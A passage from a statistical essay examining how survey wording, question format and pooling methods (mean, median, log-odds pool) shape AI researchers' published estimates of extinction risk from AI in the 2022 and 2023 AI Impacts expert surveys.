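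Those limits leave a lot of room. To see how much, compare the illustrative sample with two variants. In one, the two zeros and the 0.1% all become 1%, so nobody answers 0%. In the other, the 0.1% and one of the 1% answers become 0%, so four people do. The median and the interquartile range are the same in all three versions, and the means are between 16.1% and 16.3%. The log-odds pools are:

| Floor | No zeros | Two zeros | Four zeros |
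|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| One in a million | 7.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

With a floor of 1%, the number of zeros doesn't affect the pool, because every answer in the bottom group counts as 1%. But if the floor is lower, sets of answers with nearly the same mean and median can have very different pools.

The individual answers would settle the matter, and they are public. Grace and colleagues put the anonymised data and the full questionnaire on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research materials. The AI Impacts page for the 2023 survey also links to the full set of anonymised responses, and its page for the 2022 survey links to that year's data.

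Adamczewski has shared his code, along with survey data, in the GitHub repository *tadamcz/espai*. The code can compute the log-odds pool with or without a floor and ceiling, but so far it handles only the questions about timing. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts invites anyone to use the code for their own analyses.

A log-odds analysis of the extinction answers would take little extra work. It would require counting the answers of 0% and 100% to each question and reporting the pool for several floors, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Nobody appears to have published such figures by early December 2026, so the log-odds figures given here for the extinction questions are reconstructions from summary statistics and invented answers.

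### An estimate from the quartiles

When only the quartiles are available, averaging the log-odds of the first quartile, the median and the third quartile gives a rough log-odds pool. For the 2023 general question, these three values are likely 1%, 5% and 20%. Their log-odds are −4.60, −2.94 and −1.39, and the mean of −2.98 corresponds to a probability of about 4.9%.

This works when the answers are roughly symmetrical around the median on the log-odds scale. The quartiles of the general question are nearly symmetrical, with the first 1.65 below the median in log-odds and the third 1.56 above it.

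The method's weakness is that it ignores everything beyond the quartiles. The estimate would be 4.9% whether the lowest quarter of respondents all answered 1% or nearly all answered 0%, and whether the highest quarter answered 20% or 90%.

The illustrative sample has the same three quartiles, so its estimate is also 4.9%. This is close to the pool of 5.0% with a floor of 0.1%, but only because two errors cancel. The five highest answers average 50% on the log-odds scale, well above the third quartile of 20%. With the floor, the five lowest average 0.25%, well below the first quartile of 1%. The two gaps are in opposite directions, and each is about 1.39 in log-odds.

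With a floor of 1%, all five of the lowest answers count as 1%. The gap at the bottom disappears while the one at the top remains, and the actual pool is 7.0%, well above the estimate. With a floor of one in a million, the gap at the bottom is three times as large as the one at the top, and the pool is 2.6%. So the survey's 4.9% is a reasonable guess if respondents who typed 0 meant around 0.1%, but too high if most of them meant far less.

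The method fails when a quarter or more of the answers are 0%, because the first quartile can then be 0%. The 2022 five-outcome question is at that limit, so even a rough estimate for it requires a floor.

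## How the three direct questions compare under each summary

Each respondent saw one of the three direct questions, chosen at random, so the three groups should have contained about the same mix of optimists and pessimists. Any difference in their answers comes from either the wording or chance.

In 2023 the loss-of-control question received the highest answers and the 100-year question the lowest, but the size of the difference depends on the summary. The highest mean is about a third above the lowest, while the highest log-odds pool is roughly three times the lowest. The high loss-of-control answers are puzzling, because consistent answers to that question should not be higher than answers about AI in general.

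### The three questions side by side

| Question (2023) | Mean | Median | Quartiles (inferred) | Log-odds pool (approximate) | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.2% | 5% | 1% and 20% | 4.9% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | 19.4% | 10% | 1% and 30% | 7.3% | 51% |
| 100-year | 14.4% | 5% | 0.1% and 20% | 2.3% | 41% |

The means, medians and shares come from Grace and colleagues. The quartiles are guesses based on the published interquartile ranges, and each pool is a rough estimate made by averaging the log-odds of the two quartiles and the median. For the loss-of-control question, those log-odds are −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85, and their mean of −2.55 converts to 7.3%. For the 100-year question, they are −6.91, −2.94 and −1.39, and their mean of −3.75 converts to 2.3%.

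The comparison is fair only if the groups differ in nothing but the wording of the question. Respondents had answered other randomly chosen questions earlier in the survey, some of them about AI risks. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the random choices at each stage were independent, except for the format of the timing questions, so earlier questions should have affected all three groups about equally.

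AI Impacts assigned questions at random in the 2022 survey, except that it gave people who had taken part in certain earlier surveys the same questions again, to track their opinions over time. The direct questions were new in 2022, so this exception shouldn't have affected who saw them.

### How likely are the differences to be chance?

The standard error of a difference between two independent means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In 2023 the standard errors were 1.01 points for the loss-of-control question and 0.63 for the general question:

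√(1.01² + 0.63²) = √1.42 = 1.19

The two means were 3.2 points apart. Dividing this difference by its standard error, 1.19, gives a z of about 2.7. If the wording made no difference, z would be more than 2 away from zero only about 5% of the time, and more than 2.7 away less than 1% of the time.

| Comparison of means | Difference (points) | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control minus general, 2023 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
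| Loss-of-control minus general, 2022 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.75 |
| General minus 100-year, 2023 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Loss-of-control minus 100-year, 2023 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

Comparing three pairs of questions in 2023 gave three chances of a false alarm, so a common correction multiplies each probability by three. For the gap between the loss-of-control and general questions, this gives about 2%, which is still fairly strong evidence that the gap is real.

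The share of people who answered 10% or more provides another test, which doesn't depend on how high the highest answers were. Compared with the general question, this share was about 4 percentage points higher for the loss-of-control question (z of about 1.8) and about 6 points lower for the 100-year question (z of about 2.4). So the evidence that naming loss of control affected answers is stronger in the means, while the evidence that the deadline affected them is stronger in the shares.

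One possible reason is that the two changes in wording affected different parts of the distribution. The inferred third quartile is 30% for the loss-of-control question and 20% for the other two, which suggests that the loss-of-control question drew more high answers. High answers have the most influence on a mean. The deadline seems to have moved some answers from 10% or more to below 10%. If six people in every hundred said 5% instead of 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall by six points, but the mean would fall by only 0.3 points.

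The approximate log-odds pools have no standard errors because calculating them requires the individual answers. With those answers, a test could detect quite small differences between the questions. In the illustrative sample with a floor of 0.1%, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 2.4. If the real answers are spread similarly, pools of 4.9% for the general question and 6% for the loss-of-control question would be about two standard errors apart.

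### When the part gets a higher probability than the whole

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. So if respondents were consistent, the group asked about loss of control would have a mean, a median and a share of answers above 10% no higher than the general group's, apart from chance. All three were higher in 2023, and the mean and median were also higher in 2022.

In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Chance was a reasonable explanation for 2022 alone, when z was only 1.75, but it looks much weaker now that a larger survey has found the same pattern. Weighting the two years by their precision gives a combined difference of about 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1 and a z of 3.2.

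The 3.2-point gap in 2023 probably understates the effect of the wording, since AI could also cause a catastrophe while people remain in control of it. Many respondents took such dangers seriously. Grace and colleagues report that 73% of those asked about various scenarios for the next thirty years saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The same percentage said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

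These are levels of concern, not probabilities of extinction, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the total risk is separate from loss of control. If a quarter of it is, consistent answers to the loss-of-control question would average about 12.2% (three-quarters of 16.2%), and the actual mean of 19.4% would be more than seven points too high.

### Why naming loss of control might raise the answers

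A catastrophe may seem more likely when a question names its cause. In a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a similar design. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, but students gave it higher estimates, with a geometric mean of 3.1% against 2.2%.

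The students' estimates for the more specific disaster were about 1.4 times as high as those for the less specific one. The approximate log-odds pools of 7.3% and 4.9% have a ratio of about 1.5. The comparison is reasonable because a log-odds pool is close to a geometric mean for small probabilities, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

Tversky later developed support theory with Derek Koehler to explain findings of this kind. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and a more detailed description usually brings more supporting evidence to mind. For example, people's separate estimates for deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole. This example fits the survey less closely than the flood experiment does, because the estimates for the separate causes exceeded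 the estimate for all natural causes only when added together.

One participant's complaint also fits the idea that naming a cause matters. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey asks about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. A researcher who can't think of a mechanism might give the general question a very low answer. The loss-of-control question at least suggests one, although it doesn't explain how losing control would lead to extinction.

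Another possible explanation is that the question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", and some people may have taken the inability for granted. They would then have estimated how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control advanced AI, which is a different and usually much higher probability.

Only a minority would need to read the question this way to raise the mean to 19.4%. If they answered 50% on average and everyone else averaged 16.2%, like the general group, about 9% of respondents would be enough. If everyone else gave the more consistent average of 12.2%, it would take about 19%. Both shares seem possible for a sentence this awkward, but the 50% is an assumption.

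Some respondents may also have understood "disempowerment" more broadly when the question mentioned control. People who cannot control the most powerful systems on Earth have arguably lost much of their power already, so to someone who thinks this way, the cause named in the question is almost the same as the outcome. All three questions use the word "disempowerment", so a broad reading would not by itself make one group's answers higher than another's, but the general question encourages that reading much less.

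AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. It also reports that some respondents wrote comments about dangers other than extinction.

Differences in who skipped the question could explain only a small part of the gap. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if 4% of the loss-of-control group skipped their question and would all have answered 0%, while nobody in the general group skipped theirs, including the missing answers would lower the loss-of-control mean only to 18.6%.

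A vivid cause, a conditional reading and a broad idea of disempowerment would each produce more high answers, so the published results can't separate them. It would help to ask a version of the question that named misuse by humans instead of loss of control. If its mean was also close to or above the general question's, naming any cause probably raises the answers. The words "inability to control" would be the more likely reason for the high answers if the new version's mean was far lower.

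Until someone runs such a test, the 19.4% is a poor estimate of the risk researchers attribute specifically to loss of control. It is equally possible that the general group's 16.2% is too low because people overlook dangers that a question doesn't name.

### Adding a deadline

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general question lowered the mean and the share of respondents answering 10% or more, as one would expect, but left the median at 5%.

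Taken at face value, the two means imply that researchers expect about 89% of the total risk to fall within a century. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 76% to slightly over 100%. A high share makes sense if researchers expect advanced AI soon, and the survey's 2047 forecast for HLMI suggests they do.

Grace and colleagues also reported a combined forecast for full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every human job better and more cheaply. That forecast reached 50% much later, in 2116, 93 years after the survey. AI could cause a catastrophe long before it can do every job. If most catastrophes did require full automation, one would expect a good part of the risk to come after the 100-year deadline, and the deadline to have a larger effect than it did.

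The small effect may also mean that respondents paid little attention to the deadline. Someone with a rough sense that the risk is "about 5%" might give that answer with or without a time limit. The equal medians fit this explanation, but they would also fit careful answers from people who expect nearly all the danger to come this century.

The log-odds pool differs much more between the general question and the 100-year question than the mean does. In the rough estimate, it falls from 4.9% for the general question to 2.3% for the 100-year question. All of that difference comes from the inferred first quartile, which falls from 1% to 0.1%, because the medians and the inferred third quartiles are the same.

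Like the median, the first quartile can jump between popular answers. The general group's first quartile was 1%, so no more than about a quarter of that group answered below 1%. The 100-year group's was 0.1%, so at least about a quarter of that group answered 0.1% or less. Those shares could be 24% and 26%, or 15% and 26%. If they were 24% and 26%, the two groups would be almost identical at the low end, but the rough estimate for the 100-year group would still be half that for the general group.

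If the 100-year question also had a first quartile of 1%, its estimated pool would be 4.9%, the same as for the general question. A floor of 1% has the same effect. So the large drop in the pool depends on how many people gave very low answers and whether the difference between 1% and 0.1% should count, both of which are uncertain.

A real increase in very low answers is plausible, because a researcher who thinks dangerous AI is centuries away might put the eventual risk at several percent but the risk within 100 years at almost zero. A few such answers can change a log-odds pool considerably. The individual answers would show how many respondents gave less than 1% on each question.

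The pooled estimate for the loss-of-control question is less fragile. It is higher than the general question's 4.9% because both the median and the inferred third quartile are higher. The median only narrowly came out at 10%, but even with a median of 5%, the estimated pool would be 5.8%.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Other major events besides the release of ChatGPT happened between the two surveys. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and later that year the Center for AI Safety published a short statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Many researchers signed one or both.

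None of this had a clear effect on the two repeated questions. The mean rose by 0.5 points (standard error 1.9) for the general question and fell by 1.1 points (standard error 2.3) for the loss-of-control question. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The medians and interquartile ranges did not change, so the rough log-odds pools didn't either. The unchanged ranges are a little more informative than the medians alone, since a large shift in opinion would probably have moved at least one of the quartiles.

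The 2022 samples were too small to detect modest changes in the means. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the true change has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 5.4 points for the general question and 6.4 for the loss-of-control question. For the general question, that means a rise from 15.7% to about 21%. The surveys had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point rise on that question.

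Combining the two questions helps somewhat, giving the surveys an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4 points if opinion moved by the same amount on both. Even an unlimited number of answers in 2023 would have lowered the standard error for the general question only from 1.9 to 1.8, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller 2022 sample of 149 answers.

AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which might have affected the answers. The effect of the new order could have cancelled out a real change in opinion, although there is no evidence that it did.

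Another result supports the idea that general concern was stable. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2022 and 70% in 2023 thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. However, the mean for the five-outcome question fell by five points between the surveys.

Expectations about timing did change, with the date by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moving from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues tested this change for the half of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and found it very unlikely to be due to chance.

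If respondents expect HLMI sooner, their answers to the general and loss-of-control questions need not change, because neither question has a deadline and they can expect the same danger to arrive earlier. Answers to the 100-year question would be more sensitive, but that question was new in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

### Are the answers "mostly consistent"?

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the direct questions as "mostly consistent, with medians of 5% or 10%". Whether the answers are consistent depends on what they need to agree on.

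The three questions produced roughly similar estimates of the risk. In 2023, the mean answer to each was between 14% and 20%, and between 41% and 51% of each group answered 10% or more. Other changes of wording in the same survey had much larger effects. For example, people given fixed dates and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while people given probabilities and asked for dates put it 17 years away.

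However, the questionnaire may have caused some of this agreement. Everyone saw the five-outcome question, which gave human extinction as an example, before they reached a direct question near the end. Some people may have remembered their earlier number and repeated it, which would make the three groups more alike than if each had thought about its question afresh.

The summaries agree less about how much the questions differ. Under every summary, the loss-of-control question has a higher result than the general one, by 20% for the mean, about 50% for the approximate log-odds pool and 100% for the median. The direction of the difference is therefore well supported, but its size is not. Consistent answers would make the general result at least as high as the loss-of-control result, because the general question includes extinction from loss of control.

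The deadline lowers the mean and the share answering 10% or more, but it doesn't change the median. Its effect looks large only in the log-odds pool, and only if the floor is well below 1%. A rank-based test such as Mann–Whitney would avoid part of this problem because it uses only the order of the answers, so it needs no floor and gives the same result for percentages and log-odds.

AI Impacts concludes from the agreement between the questions that the median view of all respondents puts the general risk of catastrophe from AI at 5% or higher. Anyone who gives at least 5% to catastrophe within 100 years, or to catastrophe through loss of control, should give at least 5% to catastrophe from AI in general, and at least half of each group answered 5% or more. This is a good argument, and the puzzle about loss of control doesn't affect it much, because the general group also had a median of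 5% when asked directly.

The same reasoning fails at 10%. Of the 1,321 researchers asked directly about the general risk, only 47% put it at 10% or higher. Slightly more than half of the loss-of-control group answered 10% or more, which would imply that most researchers put the general risk that high.

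## Why the five-outcome question gives a lower mean

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey gave two probabilities for an AI catastrophe. They answered one of three direct questions, and they divided 100% among five outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean probability for that outcome was 9%, while the combined mean for the direct questions, weighted by number of answers, was 16.6%.

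This difference mostly disappears in the medians, which were 5% for the five-outcome question and 5% or 10% for the direct questions. Grace and colleagues call the two sets of answers close and take this to suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. This reading is reasonable for the medians, but the means differ by a factor of almost two.

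### A broader category with a lower figure

Differences in who answered each question can't explain the gap. The 2023 survey software did not let anyone skip the five-outcome question, so the 2,637 people who answered a direct question near the end had already answered the five-outcome one. Only 67 others answered the five-outcome question and no direct question. If all 67 had answered 0% to a direct question, the combined mean would still be 16.1%.

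The lower mean is also surprising given how the five-outcome question is worded. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, which rules out the possibility that it never arrives. And "extremely bad" is at least as broad as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", since it could include, for example, a permanent worldwide dictatorship run by people.

A consistent person could still give the lower number to the five-outcome question. They might think that weaker AI could destroy humanity before HLMI exists, and the five-outcome question excludes those futures because it assumes HLMI exists. For this to explain the two means, weaker AI would have to account for about half of the total risk. An 8.4% chance of an early catastrophe, plus 9% of the remaining 91.6%, comes to 16.6%. Few researchers seem likely to think that so much of the risk comes from weaker AI.

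A more plausible explanation is that some respondents didn't consider disempowerment extremely bad. They might rate a future in which machines govern and people live comfortably as only "on balance bad". That category had a mean of 18%, so the two bad categories together had 27%, well above the direct questions' 16.6%. But to close the gap, disempowerment would have to account for more than two-fifths of the probability in "on balance bad", which seems like a lot.

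The gap is largest among the high answers. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The 20% who answered between 5% and 10% contributed at least one point of the 9% mean. That leaves at most about eight points for those who answered 10% or more, so their average answer was at most 21% or 22%. On the general question, the same range of answers averaged at least 28%. Any explanation therefore has to account for why people give fewer answers like 50% when they divide 100% among five outcomes.

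### One box or five

In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, respondents answered the five-outcome question in a column of five boxes, from "extremely good" at the top to "extremely bad" at the bottom. Each box already contained a 0, and a total appeared underneath. A direct question had a single box, with no total and no other outcomes.

The preset zeros may have produced some extra answers of 0%, because someone who worked down the column and reached 100% after four boxes could leave the last one at 0%. This is a guess, and the effect on the mean would be small. If the quarter of respondents who put 0% on "extremely bad" in 2022 had all put 1%, the mean would have been only a quarter of a percentage point higher.

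A better explanation is partition dependence, the tendency to give the same event different probabilities depending on how a question divides the possibilities. In a 2005 paper, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start from an equal split among the listed outcomes and then adjust too little towards what they believe. In their five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

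Splitting the probability equally among the options gives a catastrophe 50% when the only options are that it happens or doesn't, and 20% when there are five outcomes. Both figures are above what most researchers believe, so respondents who started from an equal split and adjusted too little would raise both means, but they would raise the mean for the direct questions more.

To see how strong the bias would have to be, suppose every answer is a weighted average of the equal split and the person's real opinion. With a weight of about 25% on the equal split and a mean real opinion of 5.3%, the results are:

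- direct questions: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5.3% = 16.5%
- five-outcome question: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5.3% = 9.0%

This rule matches the two means but not the individual answers. It implies that nobody would answer a direct question with less than 12.5%, yet at least half of the general group answered 5% or less. The bias could instead affect only some people. If one in ten respondents had no real opinion and so answered 50% to a direct question and 20% to the five-outcome question, they alone would create a gap of three points. About a quarter of all respondents would have to answer this way to explain the full gap, which is hard to reconcile with an inferred third quartile of 20% for the general question.

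The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people who answer 50% in surveys often mean "I have no idea" rather than an even chance. Such people have less reason to put 50% on the worst outcome when the question lists five.

The five-outcome question may also give a lower mean because it names the alternatives to catastrophe. A direct question describes only the catastrophe, while the five-outcome question also lists four alternatives, including "rapid growth in human flourishing". According to support theory, listing the alternatives, which is called unpacking, makes the catastrophe seem less likely.

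In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to assign probabilities to a list of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers deleted several reasons, people should have moved all of the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. People give too little probability to possibilities that aren't listed, and a direct question about extinction doesn't list any of the good outcomes.

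For unpacking to explain the whole gap, listing the four alternatives would have to double their weight relative to the catastrophe. The combined direct mean of 16.6% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 5, and the five-outcome mean of 9% to odds of about 1 to 10.

Both effects are well established in other settings, but the survey isn't enough to confirm either, because everyone answered the five-outcome question first and the two types of question differ in wording. A cleaner test would give half of the respondents the usual five boxes and the other half a single box for the chance that HLMI's long-run impact is extremely bad. Any difference would then come from the format or from chance.

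### A much larger effect of format

In the experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), a change of format changed the answers by far more than a factor of two. As part of a study of forecasts about existential risk, they asked 912 college graduates how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. For extinction caused by AI, the study's superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave a median of 0.38%, and its AI experts gave 3%.

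In the follow-up survey, with the lightning example and answers in the form "1 in X", the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. The estimates for AI fell by about the same factor, which would put them at one in tens of millions.

The new format both added examples and had people write their answers as "1 in X", so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. The lightning example may have worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. If so, people still gave estimates well below it, since 1 in 15 million is a fiftieth of the 1 in 300,000 given for lightning.

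It is unclear how far this applies to AI researchers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, wrote in a comment on the forum post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The commenter expected it to be weaker among experts, who mostly had views on the topics already, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues likewise suggest that expertise and quantitative training may make their respondents less susceptible to the effect.

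In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study with this result and that the lower answers may not be more reliable. It is hard to tell whether they are, because feedback on accuracy is slow in this subject, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. If researchers give 5% in one format and one in a million in another, nobody can test the two answers against a series of outcomes.

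The experiment doesn't explain the gap between 9% and 16.6%, because both types of ESPAI question asked for percentages and neither gave examples of rare events. It does weaken AI Impacts' argument, in its FAQ, that the similar medians of four questions are a sign that the result is robust. If typing a percentage makes people's estimates too high, it would do so on all four questions, so the medians could be similar and still be too high.

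A format effect of this kind would also change the three summaries by very different amounts. If one respondent in ten would say 5% in the usual format and 1 in 15 million in the other, switching to the other format would lower the mean by only half a percentage point and might not change the median. It would cut the odds given by the log-odds pool by about three-quarters.

### Why the gap was small in 2022

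The five-outcome question's mean was 1.7 points below the general question's in 2022 (14% against 15.7%) and 7.2 points below it in 2023. Few people answered the general question in 2022, so chance could easily explain that year's gap. The wording of the five-outcome question did not change, so if the format were the whole explanation, the gap should have been about the same in both years.

These are the results for all five outcomes, from the survey pages of AI Impacts for 2016 and 2022 and its 2023 page:

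| Outcome | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 99% | 100% | 60% | 75% |

The 2022 mean for "extremely bad" looks like the exception, since the mean was 9% in both 2016 and 2023. Much of the 2022 increase came from very high answers. Compared with 2016, an additional 6% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 50%. If they would otherwise have answered 9%, the 2016 mean, they raised the mean by at least 2.5 points, about half of the increase.

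The mean fell by five points in 2023, which is too much to be chance. The standard deviations for this question are unpublished, but even if they were as high as the 23 points of the general question, the standard error of the change would be 1.1 points. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%, a drop of more than four standard errors.

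Answers to the direct questions do not seem to have fallen as those to the five-outcome question did. Combining the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years gives a change of about −0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.5. A true fall of five points would be more than three standard errors from that estimate.

Data handling is an unlikely cause. Grace and colleagues excluded no answers to the five-outcome question in 2023, because respondents could not enter invalid ones. Their list of exclusions for 2022 covers only the timing questions. The five means for 2022 add up to 99%, and the total would be much lower if the data had contained many blank forms recorded as five zeros. Blank forms would also have lowered the 2022 mean.

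More people stopped early in 2022, when only 76% of respondents answered the five-outcome question. Payment may be one reason, since AI Impacts offered all participants $50 in 2023 but, as Grace explains, experimented with payments in 2022 before settling on $50 for the final round. If unworried people were more likely to leave, the 2022 mean would be too high. In the extreme case where everyone who left would have put 0% on "extremely bad", the mean for all 738 respondents would have been 10.6%. But the direct questions came even later in the survey, so early departures should have raised their 2022 means too, and those means were about the same as in 2023.

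The same objection applies to explaining the lower mean by the wider range of venues in 2023, because a less worried sample should have given lower answers to both types of question. The evidence that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions is also limited, because the comparison Grace and colleagues published covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not answers about extinction.

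Differences between groups of respondents are hard to use here, partly because one published breakdown appears to be wrong. According to a table in the paper, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. If so, their median must be above 10%, but the next table gives it as 5%. The percentages in the first table may refer to a lower threshold, such as 5%. Until someone checks them against the individual answers, they are poor evidence that people who think more about AI are far more worried.

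A change in the preceding questions could have affected the five-outcome answers much more than the direct ones. In 2022 the topic just before the five-outcome question was an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most research. In 2023 only 879 people, or 32% of respondents, answered any question on that topic. About half of respondents instead rated more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the five-outcome question.

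Thinking about an intelligence explosion might make extreme outcomes easier to imagine. That effect could have faded by the time respondents reached a direct question several steps later. This is conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. The 2016 survey also included the intelligence-explosion questions, yet the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, and the mean for "extremely good" barely changed between 2022 and 2023.

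The released data would allow a partial test, because AI Impacts chose at random which 2023 respondents rated the ordinary dangers first. Anyone could compare those respondents' five-outcome answers with everyone else's. With over 1,300 people in each group, a difference of two or three points should be easy to detect.

Researchers may also have really changed their minds, becoming more certain that HLMI will arrive but less worried about what it will do. That would lower the five-outcome mean, because those answers are conditional on HLMI arriving, while the two changes could cancel out in the direct questions. The 2023 respondents did expect HLMI sooner than the 2022 respondents, but that doesn't mean they were more certain it would ever arrive.

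### Do the pooled probabilities add up to 100%?

Each respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes add up to 100%, but the pooled probabilities may not, depending on the summary.

The mean probabilities of the five outcomes always add up to 100%, apart from rounding. In 2023 they were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. Adding the means for two outcomes also gives the mean for the two combined, so the mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 18% plus 9%, or 27%.

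The 2023 medians add up to only 75% because a different respondent can be in the middle for each outcome, and the answers for most of the five outcomes are skewed, with the median below the mean. The median for the two bad outcomes together may not be 15% plus 5%. Finding it requires each respondent's total for the two.

There is little reason to rescale the medians to total 100% when reporting a single outcome, because a rescaled median is no longer the middle answer. The 2023 medians add up to 75%, so dividing each by 0.75 turns the 5% for "extremely bad" into 6.7%. The 2022 medians add up to 60%, so the same procedure turns that year's 5% into 8.3%. The rescaled figure falls from 2022 to 2023 because the medians for three other outcomes rose, even though the median for "extremely bad" was 5% both times.

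The log-odds pool can be extended to several outcomes in two ways. One is to calculate a separate pool for each outcome, treating it as an event that either happens or doesn't. The other is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then scale the results to add up to 100%. Both methods give the ordinary log-odds pool when there are two outcomes, but they can give different results when there are three or more.

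Suppose that two people, A and B, each put 10% on a bad outcome. A divides the rest equally between neutral and good, while B considers a neutral outcome almost certain otherwise:

| | Bad | Neutral | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% | 100% |
| Mean | 10% | 67% | 23% | 100% |
| Separate log-odds pools | 10% | 72.0% | 8.3% | 90.3% |
| Scaled geometric means | 12.5% | 79.1% | 8.4% | 100% |

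For the last row, the geometric means are √(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.100 for a bad outcome, √(0.45 × 0.89) = 0.633 for a neutral one and √(0.45 × 0.01) = 0.067 for a good one. Dividing 0.100 by their sum, 0.800, gives 12.5% for a bad outcome.

If A and B both give the bad outcome 10%, their pooled figure is 12.5%. The geometric mean of two different numbers is always lower than their ordinary mean, and the gap grows as people disagree more. A and B disagree only about the neutral and good outcomes, so only those two shrink. Scaling the total back up to 100% then raises the bad outcome above 10%.

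If we first merge neutral and good into "not bad", A and B both give 10% to bad and 90% to "not bad", and the pool for bad is 10%. The extra 2.5 points come entirely from their disagreement about how to split the other 90% between neutral and good. Merging outcomes never changes the mean like this. The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more outcomes, weighted averages are the only pools with this property.

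Answers of 0% cause even more trouble with five outcomes. If every outcome gets a 0% from at least one respondent, all five geometric means are zero and can't be scaled to add up to 100%. A floor avoids the zeros, but raising a respondent's 0% to 1% pushes their total above 100% unless their other answers are lowered.

For a log-odds pool of the five-outcome question, it is fairest to merge the four other outcomes before pooling. The result then doesn't depend on how finely the survey divided the good and neutral futures, and it is comparable with a pool of the direct questions, where the only alternative is that no catastrophe happens. For a chart of all five outcomes, the means are better because the medians add up to only about 75%.

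## Which way of pooling has been more accurate on resolved questions

The log-odds pool has usually been a little more accurate than the median and the mean on resolved forecasting questions. If that result applied to the extinction answers, a figure near 5% would be a better estimate of the true probability than the mean of 16.2%.

The accuracy results from resolved questions probably don't apply to the surveys' extinction answers. Most people in those tests were practised forecasters who predicted events not far ahead and later found out how they had done. The survey respondents answered once, about an event that nobody can score in time to learn from the result. Theory doesn't settle which pooling rule to use either, because each is best under some set of assumptions.

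### What each rule minimises

The mean is the figure with the smallest average squared distance from the answers, and the median has the smallest average absolute distance. In the illustrative sample, each does better on its own measure:

| Summary | Average absolute distance (points) | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 5% | 14.3 | 658 |
| Mean, 16.2% | 17.3 | 534 |

A more common measure for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability is p and a forecaster reports q, it is

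D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D(p, q) is the extra penalty the forecaster should expect for reporting q instead of p. The order of p and q matters. The mean minimises the average of D(answer, pool), and the log-odds pool minimises the average of D(pool, answer).

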